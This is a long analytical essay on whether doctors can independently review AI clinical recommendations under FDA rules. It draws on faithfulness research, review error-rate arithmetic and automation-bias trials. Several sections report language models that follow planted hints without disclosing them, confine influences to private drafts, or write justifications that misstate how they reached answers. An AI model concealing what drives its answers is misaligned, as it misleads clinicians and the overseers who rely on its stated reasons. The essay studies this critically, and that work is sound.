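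Gerke (2023), in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, describes a hypothetical case in which an opaque skin-cancer program misses an early melanoma in a Black patient because its developer trained it mainly on images of white skin. The program analyzes images, so it would be a device whatever explanation came with it. A heat map that highlighted the right mole would probably have reassured the dermatologist, but a simple breakdown of the training images by skin color would have helped her far more.

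One reply is that all explanations simplify. Barez and colleagues cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued in 2022 that an idealized account of a model can be enough for real understanding. Their own standard of faithfulness requires an explanation to identify the important causes and describe correctly how they combine, but not to describe every internal step.

The criticism that explanations imitate the opaque model also applies to some methods more than others. LIME fits a second model, but exact Shapley values are calculated from the opaque model's own outputs. They summarize its behavior, and their weakness is how much the summary leaves out. Developers can also test an explanation. If it lists kidney function as the main reason for a recommendation, they can change the kidney result and see whether the recommendation changes.

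I conclude from these replies only that an approximate explanation can still be useful, and that a developer needs evidence that it is accurate enough.

 

An explanation that matches the model for most patients may still fail for the unusual patient whose doctor most needs it.

### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

A language model produces text one fragment at a time and computes each fragment from all the text before it. Developers often have it write out steps before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The steps can influence the answer because they come before it. But the model also has the original question, and it can compute the answer from that without using the steps.

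Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with memorized patterns, and it got the correct sum. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is also correct, but the model had not used it.

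Barez and colleagues call written reasoning faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, and they leave out no critical cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

In an early experiment in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for new questions but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

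Many researchers still assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

### Does the written reasoning drive medical answers?

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasons for its answer and quote the part of the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

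That is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would usually give the same answer without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT got only about eight questions wrong to begin with, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall.

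In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 14 models, most of them small. They changed clinically meaningful details in medical exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In 72.9% of cases, the written reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug.

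Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. So the models were mostly right not to change their answers, and sound reasoning might sometimes omit a detail that makes no difference. The 72.9% figure therefore probably overstates the problem. It is harder to dismiss the team's finding that accuracy typically did not change when they cut the written reasoning short or replaced a decisive word in it. Accuracy also did not fall when they asked for answers without any reasoning.

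*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 licensing-exam questions, explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. A likely reason is that a model can recall the answer to a familiar question without working through any steps. A doctor therefore can't infer from a program's accuracy that its explanations are faithful.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) takes a more favorable view, concluding that its results rule out superficial pattern-matching. Across 3,033 combinations of hospital case and model, the quality of the written reasoning correlated strongly with the quality of the diagnosis (0.85). However, a model that reached a diagnosis first and then wrote a textbook justification would produce the same correlation, so the results do not rule out pattern-matching. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical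 reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so faithfulness needs its own test.

Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that a model's written steps matter more in hard problems, which it cannot solve without them. Exam questions may be too easy to show this. A model's reasoning about a complicated patient could be more faithful than these experiments suggest, but researchers would need to test it on such cases.

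### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers can also add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

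Real clinical text often contains hints, such as a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter or a guess that the doctor types into the program. If the software returns the doctor's guess with medical reasons but does not mention that she suggested it, she may take its answer as a second opinion.

Some language models write a long private draft before the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models had followed a misleading hint on general academic questions. Words related to the hint appeared only in the draft in 55.4% of cases, in both the draft and the visible answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The draft-only share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Young's keyword count is a crude method because a word such as "source" can appear for other reasons. Still, a doctor who sees only the final answer could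 miss much of what influenced it.

Whether a model discloses an influence can also depend on where the influence came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material from a software tool, such as a set of emails. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the clue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The experiment was not medical, but clinical software often retrieves notes from a patient's record in a similar way, so an old note could shape a recommendation without appearing in the reasons for it.

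Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete, because a short text cannot list everything that affected a large computation. They had small models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below half for the others. Repetition made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the reasoning without being named there.

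The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one is sound, and it means that hint tests alone cannot prove an explanation false. But it is less reassuring to a doctor, who reads one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation omits the factor that decided the answer, she cannot check that factor, whether the explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that the same 12 models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The percentages also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three scoring methods to one set of 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A developer could choose the method that gave its product the highest score, so a reviewer would learn little from a single "faithfulness score" unless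 she knew how the developer had obtained it.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

A language model can also cite sources, which a doctor can check without knowing how the model works. Older models cited sources badly. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared individual statements in the answers with the cited sources, for a total of 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, the sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported by the sources.

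Newer models rarely cite pages that don't exist, but the pages they cite may not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on general research questions. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and the leading models' links mostly led to relevant pages. But the cited pages supported between 24% and 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A busy reader who only glances at the cited page could therefore miss many unsupported claims that careful reading would catch.

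Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tried to make checking easier by telling 14 models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. They gave the models 222 artificial questions answerable from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections. Another language model decided whether each quotation supported its claim, and the researchers had validated its judgments against people's.

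The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the rest had partial support. For example, a quotation might support the choice of drug but not the dose in the same sentence.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found better quotations for many of its claims, which raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. The model had mostly stayed close to the guidelines but had chosen its quotations poorly. Developers can probably fix much of this by adding a step that looks for stronger quotations. But the task was easy, because the models were given the right guidelines and the text contained the answers.

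Even an exact quotation doesn't show where a model's claim came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that the process that attaches a citation can work separately from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model may produce a claim from its training and then find a passage that fits. The citation gives the doctor a reason to believe the claim, but it may not show why the model made it.

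### The real cause or a good reason

The same distinction between cause and justification applies to every kind of explanation. The cause of a recommendation is whatever made the software produce it, and a justification is a reason to think the recommendation is right. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies the correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misstates the cause, but a doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient and may find it excellent.

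If the "basis" of a recommendation means its cause, language models can hardly ever meet the independent-review criterion, because neither users nor developers can reliably identify that cause. If the basis means a justification, the models can meet the criterion whenever they give an argument that a professional can check.

The purpose of the criterion favors justification over a faithful account of how the model reached its recommendation. Congress wanted professionals to have their own grounds for a decision so that they would not rely primarily on the software. A doctor who has confirmed that a guideline recommends a drug for patients like hers has such grounds, however the software arrived at the suggestion. People also rationalize, and doctors follow a colleague's good argument without asking what prompted it. Barez and colleagues answer that human experts in critical fields face licensing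 and cross-examination, that training can teach models to conceal what drives them, and that researchers can at least try to inspect a model's internal workings. These are good reasons to want faithful explanations, but an argument can be sound even if it does not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

A justification helps a doctor less when it supports several options equally. Suppose a guideline recommends any of four blood thinners for her patient, and the software ranks one first. The guideline justifies using a blood thinner but does not explain the ranking. The software may have ranked that drug first because its name was common in the training data, and the doctor would still find nothing wrong with the stated reasons.

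Models can also write plausible arguments for wrong answers, as they did when Afolabi and colleagues gave them false hints. A reviewer who checks every stated fact can still miss one that the argument omits. Evans and Ossorio suggested that the FDA might have developers show their software's output to a panel of doctors and ask them whether it made sense. A fluent rationalization could easily pass that test, so the panel would also need to see cases where the recommendation was wrong.

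Justifications are least useful when software has found a pattern unknown to medicine. If a language model is used to justify the recommendation with a conventional medical argument, the doctor will be checking that argument rather than the pattern the recommendation is based on.

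## What makes a review independent, and when it reduces errors

A doctor can check a sound argument for a recommendation without reviewing the recommendation independently. The FDA says only that professionals should rely on "their own judgment", which leaves independence largely undefined. A professional's judgment is her own in any useful sense only if she has evidence other than the software's output, the competence to weigh it, enough time, and the authority to disagree, and if the recommendation has not already shaped her view.

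### One wrong dose and five ways to miss it

Suppose a program recommends the standard dose of an antibiotic for an 80-year-old woman with a urinary infection. The dose is too high for her because her kidneys are failing and will clear the drug slowly. A hospital pharmacist has to review the recommendation before a nurse gives the drug. The woman can still get the wrong dose if even one of the five conditions fails.

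The pharmacist may lack evidence. If she sees only the program's summary of the record, and it shows last year's kidney result, she will reason correctly to the same wrong dose. Even if this week's result is on her screen, she may lack the competence to use it, perhaps because she is newly qualified and doesn't know that the kidneys clear this drug. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, sets a demanding standard of competence, under which reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and regularly practice doing so.

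A pharmacist may know what to look up but have 30 seconds for a three-minute check because 60 other orders are waiting. Or she may find the error and approve the dose anyway, because her hospital ranks pharmacists by the number of orders they clear and every override requires ten minutes of paperwork. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this problem in its principles for human oversight, which require that reviewers know they may override the system and that doing so not harm their careers when managers measure throughput.

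The last failure is harder to notice. The pharmacist sees the recommended dose first, then the kidney result, and decides that the result is close enough to normal. If she had chosen a dose before seeing the program's, she would have picked the lower one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which people anchored on an AI's advice this way when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

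A developer can supply much of the evidence and can design the screen so that the pharmacist enters a dose before seeing the program's. But her hospital decides how many orders she reviews, what training she gets and what happens when she disagrees. The FDA's recommendations to developers are mostly about evidence.

### Approving, redoing and checking sources

A pharmacist can approve a dose by signing for it without checking it. If the program gets 10% of doses wrong and the pharmacist has approved 200 in a row, about 20 of those were probably wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure is.

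Redoing the task is independent. If the pharmacist works out the dose from the patient's record without looking at the program's answer, she can compare the two, but the program has saved her no time. The FDA's 2017 standard came close to requiring that users be able to redo the task, since it said they should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. A reviewer instead starts from the recommendation and looks for anything that would make it wrong, such as poor kidney function, an allergy or a conflicting drug.

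Reviewing existing work is often quicker than starting from scratch, but not always. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done largely by AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. A reviewer under deadline pressure will be tempted to skim.

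Confirming that a source exists is a small part of a review. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) lists what checking a scientific claim usually involves: finding the main claims and the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, checking that the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and tracking limitations. A pharmacist who opens the program's link to a dosing guideline has only located the evidence. The guideline may be genuine and relevant but still not support the program's recommendation, for example if it recommends the standard dose only for patients with healthy kidneys and this patient has kidney disease.

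### Why urgent decisions fail the FDA's test

Time is the only factor the FDA has turned into a firm rule. The agency holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

Three of the FDA's examples of software remain devices. The first analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours), and sounds an alarm. The other two are for patients with suspected strokes. One uses a radiologist's score of a brain scan to indicate whether to start a particular drug. The other uses the radiologist's findings and information from admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. All three also fail the third condition, because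 each gives a specific output or directive.

The rule keeps such software under FDA regulation but doesn't ban it. This makes sense if professional review is supposed to replace the FDA's, since a doctor doesn't have time to study validation data while treating a stroke patient.

The FDA has changed its legal argument for the rule. The 2022 guidance placed the rule under the third condition, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics objected that urgency was not part of the statutory test. The National Law Review reports that the FDA defended the 2022 guidance when it denied a petition in January 2025, then dropped urgency from its account of the third condition a year later. The FDA now discusses both urgency and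 automation bias under the fourth condition.

The critics' objection is weaker against the new version. The wording of the fourth condition implies that a professional must have some time for review, since software can hardly enable her to review something if she has no time to do it. It is less clear which decisions leave enough time, and the FDA gives no general threshold in minutes or hours. The agency would not enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it would if the software did so for acute back pain after an injury. It treats a prediction that a heart failure patient will need hospital care as time-critical, even though the software may use daily measurements. Yet its examples of software that can be exempt include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests intravenous fluids.

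### Why a heavy workload does not count

The same reasoning could apply to a doctor who is merely busy. Suppose she sees 20 patients a day, the software makes three recommendations for each, and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking them all would take four hours a day. None of the decisions is urgent, but she has no more time for each than she might have in an emergency.

In all five of its examples about what developers disclose, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". It doesn't ask the developer to show that the professional has either.

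The difference has practical reasons. A developer knows whether its product is for emergencies, but it cannot know how many patients each clinic will schedule. A doctor with a routine case can also, at least in principle, postpone the decision or ask a colleague. If a heavy workload ruled out the exemption, hardly any software would qualify.

Urgency is a poor measure of whether a professional has enough time to review a recommendation, because some checks take much longer than others. A doctor might need only seconds to confirm a stroke score that adds up five numbers, but an hour to assess the basis of a routine recommendation. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the length of an output doesn't show how long it will take to check, since a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

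*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. A developer could measure how long a sample of professionals take to review a recommendation and publish the result. The hospital would then have to give its staff that much time or accept that they were approving recommendations without reviewing them.

### The error rate after review

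Even a review that meets all five conditions can make decisions worse, because reviewers also overturn recommendations that were right. Whether it helps depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong. The miss rate, m, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right ones that she overturns. We assume for now that a reviewer who overturns a wrong recommendation always chooses the right answer instead.

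A final decision can then be wrong in two ways. The software may be wrong and the reviewer may accept its recommendation, which happens in a share e × m of all cases. Or the software may be right and the reviewer may overturn it, which happens in a share (1 − e) × f. So:

error rate after review = em + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only if em + (1 − e)f is less than e, which is the same as:

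e(1 − m) > (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she introduces one. The table shows three scenarios, with counts for 1,000 recommendations.

| e | m | f | Wrong without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 100 | 20 | 18 | 98 (9.8%) |
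| 10% | 30% | 2% | 100 | 70 | 18 | 48 (4.8%) |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 20 | 14 | 49 | 55 (5.5%) |

In the first case, the reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations and prevents a net two errors. In the second, the reviewer misses far fewer wrong recommendations and cuts the error rate by about half. The third reviewer catches errors as well as the second, but her software is much more accurate. Only 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she changes so many of the 980 correct ones to wrong answers that her review nearly triples the error rate.

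Dividing both sides of the condition by e and by f gives (1 − m)/f > (1 − e)/e. The reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong recommendation, divided by her chance of overturning a right one, must exceed the odds that the software is right. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The third reviewer overturns 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, so her ratio is only 14. A more suspicious reviewer would catch more errors, but if she also overturned right recommendations proportionally more often, the ratio would stay at 14.

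A reviewer who improved decisions when a product was new could therefore worsen them after an update made the product more accurate, even though she had not changed.

### Wrong corrections and unequal harms

The assumption that overturning an error always produces the right answer is optimistic. It holds if there are only two options, such as admitting a patient or sending him home. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor can correctly reject the software's choice and then pick another wrong one.

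If she finds the right answer for only a share r of the errors she overturns, review helps only if e(1 − m)r exceeds (1 − e)f. In the first case in the table, the small benefit becomes a small harm when r is 80%, with 10.2% of decisions wrong after review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags. When reviewers checked only flagged cases in the simulation, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if every correction succeeded, but only 17 did if 60% succeeded.

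The true share can be much lower on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it chose the right answer only 28.9% of the time. An r that low would raise the error rate after review in the table's second case from 4.8% to 9.8%.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. The third reviewer introduces 3.5 errors for each one she corrects, but her work would still reduce total harm if the average error she corrected were more than 3.5 times as harmful as the average error she introduced. That could happen if she caught fatal overdoses but also caused some unnecessary blood tests.

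A hospital therefore needs estimates of all these numbers to tell whether review helps, and miss rates vary widely. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for instance, people who reviewed court cases with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents before companies deploy them, requires the success rate of human review to be either measured or openly stated as an assumption, but the exemption does not require anyone to do either.

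### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Explanations can lower the miss rate, but many don't. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In their main example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI blindly. If the AI draws its route, she can follow the line and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

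The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's argument is bad, but there might be another way through. The check's usefulness also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a drawing of the route to that exit doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the other two routes. Fok and Weld predict that seeing the shortest route to each exit would help her.

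Medical recommendations can resemble either maze. If the program in the earlier example had recommended a reduced dose and shown the pharmacist this week's kidney result next to the relevant line of the guideline, she could have confirmed the recommendation about as easily as a route drawn through a maze. But when software ranks one of four suitable blood thinners first, giving reasons only for that drug is like showing one route out of three. The doctor also needs to see the case for the other three drugs.

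The credits SHAP assigns to inputs usually don't make checking easier, because they describe only the model. Some answers are also impossible to check when the doctor needs them. One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. A surgeon can check the inputs and the evidence behind the estimate, but even the patient's survival would not show whether an estimate of 20% had been right.

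Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments, grouped by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on treating sepsis, the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the experiments had been published, and five successes are not many.

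To account for the pattern, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. An explanation that leaves the effort unchanged gives them no new reason to check, so they rely on the AI as much as before.

However, making recommendations easier to check may not reduce errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Clinicians could also use the time saved to see more patients rather than to check more carefully.

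### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has an extreme example of an answer that is hard to find but easy to verify. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operator that keeps no such part within itself.

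Anthropic released the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but Lean needs every step. Two outside checking programs accepted the main theorems, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).

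Other people could then repeat the check. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. To test whether one of the checkers would catch a flaw, the auditors removed an axiom that the proof needed, and the checker rejected the altered version.

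None of this required anyone to know how Claude found the construction. The checkers have no built-in operator theory either. They only confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so their miss rate and false override rate are both close to zero. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is an even clearer example. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the 17.4-million-line proof.

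People still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they wanted to prove. Go Check Yourself compared the formal statement with the original problem and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found such operators in the 1980s. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

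These proofs show that people can independently review an opaque model's answer if it comes with something they can check completely. Medical recommendations can rarely be checked completely, because no formal statement defines the best treatment for, say, an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, and the evidence about her is incomplete and sometimes wrong. A computer can confirm parts of a recommendation, such as the arithmetic of a dose or whether a drug is on a list of known conflicts, but the rest depends on someone's judgment.

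### When the model knows more than the reviewer

That judgment may be worse than the model's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 correct answers wrong, because the physicists who supplied the problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. The physicists found the errors when the researchers went back to them.

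The physicists were experts who had worked out their solutions without seeing the model's answers. Their review was about as independent as a review can be, and it still produced false overrides. They discovered these errors by reworking the problems, which had definite answers. A doctor who replaces a good treatment with a slightly worse one will probably never find out, because the patient might have recovered, or failed to recover, on either treatment.

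As software improves, a reviewer who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong. In the third case in the table, she overturns 63 of 1,000 recommendations, and 49 of those 63 (78%) were right. Fok and Weld argue that people should rely on whoever is more likely to be correct, given what they know at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

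A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still improve the result if she can recognize when the software fails. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. In medicine, the reviewer's advantage will often be a fact the software did not have. A pharmacist who knows that the software used last year's kidney result has a good reason to overturn its dose, even if it chooses doses better than she does.

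## What professionals do when they review AI recommendations

Review reduces errors only if professionals catch enough wrong recommendations without overturning too many right ones. Researchers have studied both, usually by giving doctors or nurses written or photographed cases with advice that is sometimes wrong. In most of these experiments, people moved toward the advice whether it was right or wrong. The rate at which they followed wrong advice ranged from under a fifth to four-fifths. They also rejected a good deal of right advice, and in some experiments this did more damage than following wrong advice.

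### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In the best-known early experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the experiment didn't use a real AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

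In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in JAMA in which clinicians diagnosed patients from vignettes (short case descriptions). McKnight's Senior Living reports that they were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model's explanations were included. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions made no statistically significant difference. Accuracy was 61.7% without them and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

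In the trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty doctors worked through complex vignettes, some with their usual reference sources and others with GPT-4 as well. The trial included no planted errors. Sánchez gives the median scores as 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. To explain why the doctors gained so little from using it, Goh and colleagues suggested that they may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

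### Wrong advice from language models

Later trials have looked more closely at what happens when a language model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

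The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were right. If that group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it averaged about 62% on the other three. Some doctors in the second group may also never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the second group did worse than it would have done without AI.

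*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial that included consultations without AI, and any wrong suggestions were the software's own mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor did not see its suggestions. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones.

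The background suggestions provide a useful comparison because a doctor can make the same mistake as the software without being influenced by it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if she had seen it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if she had not. So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway. Seeing the suggestion may account for the other 17 percentage points, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain the gap.

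When the suggestion was right, doctors agreed with it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they had seen it and 47 of 73 (64%) if they had not. Seeing a suggestion increased agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the doctors apparently did not become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They did better overall because the assistant was right in more than 60% of consultations.

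This trial probably overstates the assistant's benefit somewhat. Doctors could not look anything up in the unassisted consultations, although they could in a real clinic, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of consultations, but accuracy was 8 points lower with it in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these differences by difficulty as exploratory.

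In both trials, the danger was that doctors would follow a wrong suggestion, but doctors can also overlook what the software fails to mention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. Explaining the software's output would not have helped these readers much, because the software gave no prompt for the cancers it missed.

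People also over-rely on advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Congress could reasonably have expected doctors to treat software like a colleague whose reasoning they can question, but doctors don't always question their colleagues.

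### Reasons, lists and heat maps

The independent-review criterion rests on the assumption that professionals rely less on a recommendation when they can see the basis for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a medical journal, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI advice. The other radiologists received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

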